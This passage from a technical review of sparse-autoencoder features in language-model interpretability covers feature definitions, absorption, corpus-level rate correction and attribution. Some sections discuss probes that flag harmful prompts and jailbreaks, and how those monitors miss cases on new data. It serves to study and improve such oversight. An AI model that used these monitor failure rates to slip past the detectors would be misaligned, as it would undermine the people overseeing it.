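Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that earlier work usually identifies a feature with its decoder column, which makes the feature a direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace such as a line or a plane, and treat whether it means anything to a human as a separate empirical question. Under these definitions, x = (1, 1) extends 1.41 units along d₃ whichever text it came from, so nothing about it is ambiguous. But this length isn't a feature activation, because the vector (1, 0) extends 0.71 units along d₃ even though feature 3 is off.

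A feature can also be the function that the encoder computes, a detector defined on inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) study this function but call it a "latent". They reserve "feature" for the idealised human concept that a latent may or may not represent, and they judge each latent by how well it classifies. Liu and Deng define a feature as a detector paired with a direction. The encoder's weights determine when the feature activates, and the decoder column determines what it adds to x.

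If an encoder returns 1 for feature 3 at x = (1, 1), then detector 3 fired by definition, but its firing may not reliably indicate a recipe. Suppose an encoder returns feature 3 alone at (1, 1) and the correct code everywhere else. Detector 3 then fires on every recipe, but only 51% of the tokens it fires on come from recipes.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) instead defines a feature as a human-interpretable input property that the model's activations encode. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives nearly the same definition. Under this definition, whether a text is a recipe is a fact about the text. It is a latent cause of x that the encoder has to estimate and may get wrong.

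Mencattini and colleagues describe this estimation in terms of probability. If the noise is Gaussian, minimising the usual SAE objective amounts to finding the most probable code under an assumed distribution that favours sparse codes. At x = (1, 1), that distribution favours a recipe, so even an estimator that minimised the objective perfectly would choose the recipe, which is the less likely cause.

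Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that a feature's causal role determines its concept. This role includes both the inputs that activate the feature and its effect on the model's output. Joshi and colleagues add that nobody has the true concept labels for a language model, so they ask what an analyst can discover through a particular kind of interaction. In their example, an analyst can't tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking at them or weighing them, but can do so with a magnet.

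Interventions on x cannot distinguish between feature activations that produce the same x. Subtracting (1, 1) from x lowers the output by 1.5 whether the token came from a recipe or a French legal text. An intervention on the text, such as deleting the list of ingredients, might distinguish the two cases. If features are defined as whatever best predicts the effects of interventions, then how ambiguous their activations are depends on which interventions the analyst can perform.

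### How a direction gets its name

Feature labels mix these meanings. The standard pipeline names a feature based on the texts where its encoder's output is highest, so researchers who then use the decoder column are applying a label that came from the encoder.

A feature's name can therefore be wrong even when its direction is exactly right. If the encoder always chooses feature 3 at x = (1, 1), about half the tokens that activate feature 3 aren't from recipes, so a language model shown a sample of the activating tokens would probably describe d₃ as a mixture of two unrelated topics.

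Joshi and colleagues add that even if a description correctly predicts when a feature activates on new text, this doesn't establish that the feature corresponds to the concept described.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the encoder to choose directions for an intervention. They wrote an example in which a user asks how to hack a computer and the assistant refuses. They then looked for features that fired often and strongly on the assistant's tokens, and used some of them to steer Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. Successful steering is evidence that these directions can cause refusals, but it doesn't test whether the encoder activates these features whenever the model refuses.

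Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of naming features from their outputs:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A language model then writes a description from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.
- **TokenChange** sets the feature's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most.

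VocabProj doesn't use the encoder at all. TokenChange replaces the encoder's value with a fixed one, so errors in that value matter much less.

The researchers scored each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model generated text while the researchers amplified either this feature or one of two random ones. The description passed if a judge model could use it to pick out the set of texts generated with this feature amplified, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

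For SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's main activation vectors, descriptions based on inputs passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 55% for descriptions from two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. Descriptions based on the combined data from both output methods passed the input test 53% of the time, only 3.5 points below those based on inputs. Adding input data to output data improved both scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the output test is fairly noisy, and that output-based descriptions work only for concepts that the vocabulary can express.

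They also compared input-based and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output-based description was more general or covered a different aspect of the feature. But different descriptions don't prove that the encoder is wrong. For example, one feature activated on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

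Output-based names can also help when the encoder provides no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based names and tokens to write prompts for 1,850 features that had never activated on the text in a public database. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main activation vectors and 9% of those from MLP layers. But most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show that these features activate in ordinary text.

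Liu and Deng tested whether the output tokens suggested by a feature's decoder column match what the feature does. They selected features whose decoder columns promoted a coherent group of tokens and removed each one on the prompt that activated it most. In 88–100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing another feature of matched size did. But by the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models had a coherent group of output tokens, so most of them can't be named this way.

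Naming a direction by its effect on the output avoids the encoder's mistakes, but it can't resolve the ambiguity at x = (1, 1). Adding d₃ to an activation vector has the same effect as adding both d₁ and d₂, so that effect doesn't determine whether d₃ should be called "recipes" or "French legal text".

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that a feature can have the right direction while its encoder misses many of the tokens where the concept is present. They call this feature absorption, and it happens when one concept implies another. For example, "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can reconstruct its activation vector with only a "short" feature if that feature's direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The "starts with S" feature then stays off. Absorption works the same way as tilting the Paris direction towards France.

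They demonstrated it with four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four features. One general feature was on for 25% of inputs, and each of the others for 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then let one of the other features, the specific one, be on only when the general one was on. The general feature's decoder column was still exactly right, but its encoder missed every input where the specific feature was on, a fifth of those it should have detected. The specific feature's encoder fired on the right inputs, but its decoder column pointed along the sum of the two true directions, about 45 degrees from the correct one. An analyst would therefore find fault with the specific feature when comparing directions, but with the general feature when testing the two as classifiers.

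Their proof calculates how much this arrangement saves. Let d_g be the general direction and d_s the specific one, both of length one and perpendicular. Let δ be the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder uses the weights d_g − δd_s for the general feature and d_s for the specific one, and the decoder columns are d_g and d_s + δd_g. When both features are on, the encoder returns 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ, as in the Paris example. If p is the probability that both features are on and q the probability that only the general one is, the average sum of the activations is

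p(2 − δ) + q.

This sum decreases as δ increases, so a penalty on the activations favours full absorption. The proof allows the specific column to grow longer, which alone would reduce the penalty. But the result also holds for columns of length one, where full absorption lowers the sum from 2 to about 1.41 when both features are on.

In this case, x determines both true activations, because the two directions are perpendicular. But better inference on the learned dictionary wouldn't recover them. With columns d_g and d_g + d_s, the only exact code for x = d_g + d_s has the specific feature on and the general one off. That code is correct for the learned dictionary but wrong for the original concepts, which are both active. Training with a different encoder might still help. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites earlier work in which an encoder similar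 to matching pursuit captured hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs missed.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers another interpretation, in which absorption replaces the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. The general feature then means something like "starts with S, but isn't a word with its own feature". It can be a perfectly accurate detector of that category, and the mistake is in labelling it "starts with S".

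Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model to name the first letter of each word and trained a linear probe to predict that letter from the activation vector. In a public dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

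Ablating feature 1085 on "short" had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant once the probe's direction was removed from feature 1085. So the activation vector contained the first letter and the model used it, even though the feature people would label "starts with S" was off.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only tokens where the main features are completely off and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. All these results come from spelling tasks, where the correct answer is easy to check. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same first-letter task, so it's unclear how common absorption is for concepts such as deception.

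Absorption can also make an activation too small without turning it off. In another artificial test, the specific feature was on without the general one 5% of the time. When both were on with a true strength of 1, the encoder returned only 0.67 for the general feature. An analyst who checked only whether the feature fired would miss this error.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a related case, in which a dictionary represents a family such as fruit with one shared direction and doesn't give apples and bananas their own. It derives a threshold for when this is the cheaper code,

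λ_c = α²k / (k − 1),

where k is the number of specific features that are on together and α is the size of the detail that each adds to the shared direction. One can get this formula by supposing that the shared direction leaves out k details, at a cost of α² each, but saves k − 1 active features, at a cost of λ each. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two specific features and about 0.28 for ten. The shared direction is the cheaper choice when λ is above the threshold, so a stronger sparsity penalty can remove the specific directions altogether.

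### The network receives only x

One might object that the correct code doesn't matter, because later layers receive x, not z. If two codes give the same x, as those for a recipe and a French legal text do, the later layers must compute the same result in both cases.

This is correct for effects that pass through x alone. An analyst can predict the effect of any specified change to x without knowing which code produced x. For instance, Liu and Deng remove a feature by subtracting z_j d_j from x. The effect depends only on x and the subtracted vector, even if the feature's name or inferred activation is wrong. A harmful effect also cannot depend on a difference between the two texts if that difference reaches the output only through x.

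The objection doesn't apply when an encoder misses information that x does contain. The activation vector for "short" contained the word's first letter, and the model used that information. An analyst who relied on feature 6510 would therefore have misunderstood the model's computation as well as the text.

Claims about the input text also remain open. An analyst who wants to find every recipe still needs to distinguish recipes from French legal texts, even if the model's later layers treat them alike. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using features to detect bias or deceptive behaviour, where missing a case could be serious.

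The model may also have the missing information at another position. A transformer's attention layers let a later token use the activation vectors of earlier ones. A recipe and a French legal text could give the same x at one token but different vectors at the tokens around it, so the model could still respond to them differently. An earlier layer might also have passed the difference to another token before it disappeared from x.

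When Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B, ablating features at the original word had little effect after layer 17 because attention had already moved the first-letter information to the last token of the prompt. A small effect at one token therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the information.

It also matters which part of the model the dictionary is trained on. He et al. train SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its results. The residual stream contains everything that later layers receive directly for a token. An MLP's output is only one part of that total, so if x is an MLP output, information missing from x can still reach later layers through the rest of the residual stream.

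Finally, the objection depends on the network running on the original x. He et al. sometimes replace x with the SAE's reconstruction to measure how much of its performance the model keeps. The later layers then receive a vector built from the inferred code, so any encoder error that changes the reconstruction can change the output.

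## Which claims hold for a corpus but not for a single token?

An analyst may be able to work out how many tokens come from recipes without being able to tell which ones do. An instance-level claim concerns one particular token ("this token comes from a recipe"), while a population-level claim concerns a rate, an average or an association over many tokens ("4% of these tokens come from recipes"). Data can sometimes settle population-level claims even when they don't determine the code for any token.

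### Recovering rates without codes

In the three-feature example, the entries of x are x₁ = z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₂ + z₃. Each entry averages 0.24, so any rates of the form (0.24 − t, 0.24 − t, t) fit the averages. Averaging over more tokens doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the same null space as before.

The covariance does remove it. The two entries have only z₃ in common, so if the features are independent,

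cov(x₁, x₂) = var(z₃) = 0.0384.

Each entry has a variance of 0.1984. Subtracting feature 3's variance of 0.0384 leaves 0.16 for feature 1 and the same for feature 2. An on-or-off feature with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which equals 0.0384 when p is 0.04 or 0.96, and 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8. The rates must be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04 for features 1, 2 and 3, because no other combination gives each entry its average of 0.24. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error for feature 3's rate would be about 0.3 percentage points.

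The analyst can also calculate from these rates that 40% of the tokens with x = (1, 1) come from recipes, but cannot tell whether any particular one does.

The same subtraction works when x determines no code. In the version where each activation is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the covariance is 1 and each entry has a variance of 2, so every activation has a variance of 1. But variance alone doesn't show how often a feature is on, because a feature that is rarely on but strong can have the same variance as one that is often on but weak. Distinguishing them takes higher cumulants, such as those used to identify the directions.

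If the features are independent, the covariance of x is a sum of the matrices d_j d_jᵀ weighted by the features' variances. The covariance therefore determines every variance if these matrices are linearly independent. For activation vectors with 768 entries, up to 295,296 such matrices can be linearly independent, but at most 768 columns of D can be. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, the linear map from codes to x therefore always has a nonzero null space, but the covariance may still determine all 4,096 variances.

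The matrices also overlap less than the directions do. Two unit-length columns with a cosine of 0.5 give matrices with a cosine of 0.25. But squaring the cosine removes its sign, so two nearly opposite columns give nearly identical matrices, and the covariance then determines little more than the sum of the two sources' variances. Eriksson and Koivunen's example with four sources in a plane violates the condition completely. The matrices for (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to twice the sum of the other two, which is why variance could move from one source to another.

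Reconstruction error makes the method fragile in practice. The standard SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M leaves about 17% of the squared length of x unexplained, while an average feature out of 4,096 accounts for about 0.02%. A small part of the error could easily exceed a rare feature's variance.

### When features are correlated

Without independence, the covariance of the two entries has four terms:

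cov(x₁, x₂) = var(z₃) + cov(z₁, z₂) + cov(z₁, z₃) + cov(z₂, z₃).

Suppose French legal texts make up 5% of tokens instead of the 4% that independence predicts, while the rates of the three features stay the same. The covariance rises to 0.0484. An analyst who still assumes independence would estimate the recipe rate at 5.1% and the rates of the other two features at 18.4% each. These estimates imply an average of 0.235 for each entry instead of the actual 0.24, so with a large enough sample the analyst could tell that something is wrong but not identify the cause.

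Without an assumption about how the features are related, even the full distribution of x gives only a range for the rate of recipes. Recipes account for all the tokens at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), which make up 1.44% of the total, and for an unknown share of the 6.4% at (1, 1), so their rate could be anything from 1.44% to 7.84%.

Larger dictionaries make this worse. With 4,096 features there are about 8.4 million pairwise covariances, but the covariance matrix of a 768-entry vector gives only 295,296 equations. An analyst would have to assume that nearly all the pairs are uncorrelated, or know how they are related.

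### Counting what the encoder returns

Most studies estimate the rates by running an encoder on every token and counting how often each feature is on. The errors in this method differ from those in solving equations for the rates.

The earlier encoder returns feature 3 alone at (1, 1) and the correct code everywhere else. Its codes are the sparsest on-or-off codes that fit x.

| Quantity | True value | From the encoder's codes |
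|---|---|---|
| Tokens with feature 3 on | 4% | 7.84% |
| Tokens with feature 1 on | 20% | 16.16% |
| Tokens with features 1 and 2 both on | 4% | 0.16% |

As before, only 51% of its detections of feature 3 are recipes. More data would make the analyst more certain of the wrong rate for feature 3 without correcting it. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 7.3% to 8.4% with 10,000 tokens, and from 7.79% to 7.89% with a million.

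The encoder's 7.84% is the highest rate the data allow. An encoder that returned the most probable code would return features 1 and 2 at (1, 1) and detect recipes on 1.44% of tokens, the lowest rate the data allow. So the best guess for each token gives a poor estimate for the corpus. An encoder that returned 0.4 for feature 3 at (1, 1) would get the average exactly right, even though no token has an activation of 0.4. But choosing 0.4 would require already knowing the rates.

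The encoder distorts co-occurrence most. If features 1 (French text) and 2 (legal text) were independent and had the rates in the right-hand column, both would be on for 2.6% of tokens. The encoder turns both on for only 0.16%, so French and legal text seem to occur together less often than chance, when they are unrelated.

Errors in the codes also distort comparisons with other information about the text. Suppose readers save 30% of recipes and 10% of everything else. The saving rate is 20.2% among tokens with feature 3 on, because about half of them aren't from recipes, and 10% among the rest. The apparent difference is 10.2 percentage points, which is 51% of the true difference of 20 points.

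Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the standard formula for an explanatory variable measured with random error. The estimated coefficient shrinks by the factor

var(true value) / (var(true value) + var(error)).

This formula assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that errors in categories can't meet this assumption, because an error always replaces the true category with another. For instance, the encoder can wrongly turn on feature 3 only when the token isn't from a recipe.

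In the example, the errors also depend on the other features, so they can create an association as well as weaken one. Suppose half the readers of French texts live in France, compared with 10% of other readers, and recipes make no difference. The wrong detections of feature 3 are all French legal texts, so 34% of the readers of "recipe" tokens live in France, compared with 17% of the rest, even though the true difference between recipe tokens and other tokens is zero.

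An analyst could avoid this error by using covariances again. Splitting the corpus by where the reader lives leaves the three features independent within each part, because that label depends on only one of them. The covariance then gives a recipe rate of 4% in both parts. But if the label depended on both French and legal text, splitting by it would generally make those two features correlated, and the calculation would fail.

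### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

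p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The encoder turns feature 3 on for every recipe, so its sensitivity is 1. It also turns the feature on for 3.84 of the 96 non-recipes in every 100 tokens, so its specificity is 0.96. The corrected rate is (0.0784 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 0.04, which matches the true rate.

To find the sensitivity and specificity, the analyst needs a sample of recipes and a sample of other texts. Someone has to sort them by reading the text, since x can't be used to distinguish them at (1, 1). For rare features, the specificity must be estimated precisely. Here an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate from 4% to 3% or 5%. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of half a point takes about 1,500 tokens that aren't from recipes.

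The sample also has to come from a corpus with a similar mix of text. If a second corpus had the same 4% of recipes, but French and legal text each made up 30% instead of 20%, the encoder's specificity would fall to 0.91, and it would turn feature 3 on for 12.6% of tokens. Someone comparing the two corpora would conclude that the second has far more recipes, and correcting with the old specificity would still give 9% instead of 4%. Trained encoders can also make more errors on combinations of features missing from their training data, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found.

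Associations can be corrected too. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) corrects regression coefficients for a categorical explanatory variable that is sometimes recorded wrongly. The method needs the rate of each true category and the probability of each observed category given the true one, but not the true category of any individual observation. For the readers who save recipes, these quantities give the 51%, and dividing 10.2 points by it recovers the true 20.

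That division is valid only if the wrong detections are unrelated to the label once we know whether the token is a recipe. Applying it to the readers in France would raise the spurious difference from 17 points to 33.

### Corpus studies

Recent studies use SAE features to find differences between collections of text. Most count features rather than recovering rates from covariances, and how much their conclusions depend on the codes varies with what they do after counting.

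*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) runs every document through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of who or what wrote the document. It records which of the SAE's 65,536 features activate anywhere in it and looks for features whose frequency differs most between collections. In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 and nine other models answered the same 1,000 prompts. The SAE features suggested, among other things, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the other models. A second language model then judged whether each answer did this. By its judgments, Grok-4's answers did so 20 percentage points more often.

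The SAE's errors affect which differences the researchers notice, but the published sizes of those differences come from the second step, in which a model reads the text. The design therefore supports a claim about how often Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities, to the extent that this judge is reliable. Correcting the judge's count would require a separate validation sample.

Jiang and colleagues also search for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is 1 for features that always occur together, 0 for independent features and −1 for features that never occur together. In the example, the sparsest codes give −0.43 for French and legal text, although the true value is 0. To test the method, they added 10 texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 others. The SAE features revealed the planted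 correlations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only in some shuffles of the data.

They also had a judge recheck pairs found in real text, and these pairs were generally more strongly correlated than those proposed by other methods. Such checks catch false correlations but can't reveal true ones that the codes hide, as the codes at (1, 1) hide French legal texts. Jiang and colleagues name feature absorption, which can hide a concept in the same way, as a weakness of their approach.

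Their most convincing result depends least on the codes. In training data for Tulu-3, a language model, they noticed that features for mathematics and lists in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many solutions ended with the sentence "I hope it is correct." When they gave the trained model new prompts, it had learned to produce the sentence, most reliably for problems with several parts and a named character, including some about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained from the same base model, never produced it. This conclusion rests on the model's output, so it would hold even if every SAE activation had been wrong.

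*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) proposes a method for economists who collect free-text answers in surveys and experiments. For each answer, the method sets an SAE feature's indicator to 1 if the feature activates on any token. It then tests whether each indicator differs between groups, such as people who did and didn't receive some information. With 10,000 indicators, 100 of them truly affected, ordinary tests at the 5% level would select about 595, of which 83% would be false. Carlson's procedure instead limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, for a k the researcher chooses.

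This guarantee applies to the indicators. Carlson describes sampling as the fundamental source of uncertainty, so a confidence interval accounts for the chance of having surveyed different people but not for the chance that the encoder is wrong. If the information made people write more French legal text, the test would correctly find an effect on indicator 3, but it would be a mistake to call it an effect on recipes. Carlson partly guards against this mistake by having a language model describe each selected feature from the study's own answers, then scoring the description on held-out answers.

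Some encoder errors also have little effect on comparisons between randomised groups. If recipes rise from 4% to 8% and nothing else changes, the encoder's count rises from 7.84% to 11.68%, an increase of 3.84 points instead of 4. Both counts are much too high, but the difference between them is nearly right because the errors are almost the same in both groups.

Setting the indicator to 1 when any token is active can produce many false positives in long documents. If errors were independent, a feature that wrongly activates on one token in 1,000 would mark 39% of 500-token documents that lack the concept.

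Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, address the gap between a feature and its name directly. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on numerical summaries of whole texts and selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then describes each one in words. They prove a bound on how far the outcome difference for the described concept can be from the difference for the feature. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the two differ by at most

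(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share with the feature off).

For feature 3 and the concept "recipe", the bound is 0.49 / 0.92 = 0.53, so an apparent difference of 0.17 in where readers live is compatible with a true difference of zero. Even with precision and recall of 95% and a rare concept, the bound is about 0.05, so the true difference could still be zero when the apparent one is a few percentage points. The bound describes the worst case, and researchers can test the concept itself afterwards by reading texts.

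HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses across headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for other methods. These results support claims that certain concepts predict clicks, a speaker's party or ratings. They don't establish that a concept causes the outcome, or that the feature detects the concept in any given text.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) starts instead from texts already labeled for the concept and looks for SAE features that predict the label consistently across several regressions. The labels help the researchers avoid irrelevant features, but a feature can predict a label well and still give a poor count of the concept. Feature 3 would predict "recipe" better than either of the others, even though it doubles the rate.

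*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The error rates help explain why, since someone searching for concepts can read the texts and discard false leads, while someone acting on a single detection has no such check.

### Flagging a single prompt

Each time a detector classifies a prompt as harmful or not, its output is a claim about that one prompt, so no later averaging or correction can repair its mistakes on individual prompts.

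Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often individual features miss text that should activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 examples that had activated it, asked for 10 similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

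Most features did well. With only ten texts per feature, one with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores. Tian and colleagues also excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because those features were too rare or didn't activate on shortened examples, and they suspect this favours simpler features.

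Low sensitivity can be corrected when estimating how often a concept appears in a corpus. If a feature fires in a fifth of the cases where the concept is present and never fires when it is absent, the analyst can multiply the measured rate by five. But if such a feature stays off for a single prompt, that is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE features as detectors of harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained the detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. A linear probe on the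 whole activation vector was nearly perfect on both the training data and the new data.

The probe's success means x contained the information, so an ambiguity like the one at (1, 1) can't explain the failure. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of x also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE discarded some of the information needed for detection. Smith and colleagues add that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE might be working as intended.

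During the same project, the SAE features helped them notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. This claim is about the dataset as a whole, and they could confirm it by looking at the prompts. They think simpler methods would probably have found the problem too.

Some comparisons favour probes on sparse codes over ordinary probes. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' probing tests, codes from per-input inference with a learned dictionary beat those from TopK autoencoders on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, they were the only codes learned without labels that also beat the raw activation vectors. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that detectors of personal information built on SAE features transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes,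 although Goodfire is describing its own product.

A probe trained on labels doesn't have to recover z, so it can support instance-level claims about anything that x determines, but nothing more. In the three-feature example, a recipe detector must either miss the 64% of recipes that lie at (1, 1) or also flag the French legal texts there.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives error rates for a small neural network that reads the activation vectors of Llama-3.1-8B without an SAE. Its precision and recall were 0.997 and 0.985 on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. They were lower on two other safety datasets, at 0.841 and 0.814 on Beavertails and 0.858 and 0.814 on AEGIS. So on Beavertails it missed 19% of harmful cases, and 16% of its alarms were false.

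Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If half the cases in the Beavertails test were harmful, the false-alarm rate would be about 15%. In use, where perhaps one prompt in 100 is harmful, the same detector would flag 16% of prompts, and only 5% of those flags would be correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction could recover the overall rate of 1%, but an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would move the estimate by about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1% being estimated.

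## What can still be said about how much a feature contributed to an output?

A feature can be active on a token without affecting the model's output there. To measure its effect, researchers divide an output, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words, among the active features. Each feature's share is called its attribution.

The division is simplest when the output is a weighted sum of the entries of x, as in the three-feature example, where g = (1, 0.5). Substituting x = Dz gives

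g·x = z₁(g·d₁) + z₂(g·d₂) + z₃(g·d₃),

so the attribution of feature j is z_j(g·d_j). The second factor, g·d_j, is the feature's sensitivity, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the output. The three sensitivities are 1, 0.5 and 1.5.

At x = (1, 1) the output is 1.5, and the attributions depend on which code the analyst uses.

| Code | Feature 1 (French) | Feature 2 (legal) | Feature 3 (recipe) | Total |
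|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The last row is possible only if activations are graded.

### The changes sum to zero

Two codes that give the same x differ by a vector n in the null space of D. Replacing z with z + n changes the attribution of feature j by n_j(g·d_j). The sum of these changes is

n₁(g·d₁) + n₂(g·d₂) + n₃(g·d₃) = g·Dn = 0,

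because Dn = 0. The total attribution is therefore fixed, and any credit that one feature loses goes to others. Moving from the first row of the table to the second, for example, changes the attributions by −1, −0.5 and +1.5.

Some claims about a single feature's attribution hold for every code. If feature j's sensitivity, g·d_j, is zero, its attribution is zero. If activations can't be negative, a feature's attribution can't have the opposite sign to its sensitivity, so the recipe feature can't lower this output under any code.

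The size of an attribution is less constrained and can exceed the total. Suppose the dictionary also contains d₄ = (−1, 0), the opposite of d₁. The code (1 + t, 1, 0, t) then fits x = (1, 1) for any t ≥ 0. At t = 10, feature 1 has an attribution of 11 and feature 4 has −10, although the output is still 1.5. A sparsity penalty discourages such codes, but trained dictionaries often contain the nearly opposite columns that make them possible.

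Average attributions over a corpus can be easier to determine. With a linear readout, a feature's average attribution is its average activation times its sensitivity. An analyst can recover the rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04 from covariances, and these give average attributions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.06, which add up to the average output of 0.36. An encoder that always returns feature 3 at (1, 1) gives about 0.16, 0.08 and 0.12. The total is still right, but the recipe feature's attribution is twice what it should be.

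### Which quantities depend on the code

The same distinction applies to other outputs and interventions. If an intervention adds a small vector Δ to x, an output F(x) changes by about Δ·∇F(x), where the gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the output changes with each entry of x. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use the average of this quantity over prompts to compare interventions. Δ depends on the code for ablation, which subtracts z_j d_j, but not for steering, which adds a chosen amount of d_j.

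| Quantity for feature j | Formula | Depends on the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | d_j·∇F(x) | No |
| Effect of adding a fixed amount c | F(x + c d_j) − F(x) | No |
| Activation times gradient | z_j(d_j·∇F(x)) | Yes |
| Effect of ablation | F(x) − F(x − z_j d_j) | Yes |
| Sum of activation times gradient over all features | x·∇F(x) | No, if Dz = x |

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses transcoders, which are SAE variants that predict an MLP's output from its input. It calculates one feature's contribution to a later feature by multiplying the first feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder column and the later feature's encoder weights. The dot product is the same for every input, so any ambiguity about the contribution on a particular input comes from the activation.

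Guo and colleagues used four pairings of a model and an SAE, from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to test how well gradients predict the effects of interventions. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's strength did so in 17–35%.

In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activation vector only a quarter as much but raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

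These results support the gradient formula, but they don't test whether the codes are correct. The prediction and the ablation both use the encoder's z_j, so they would agree even if the encoder had chosen the wrong feature.

### When the rest of the network is nonlinear

Suppose the output in the example has a threshold:

F(x) = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1).

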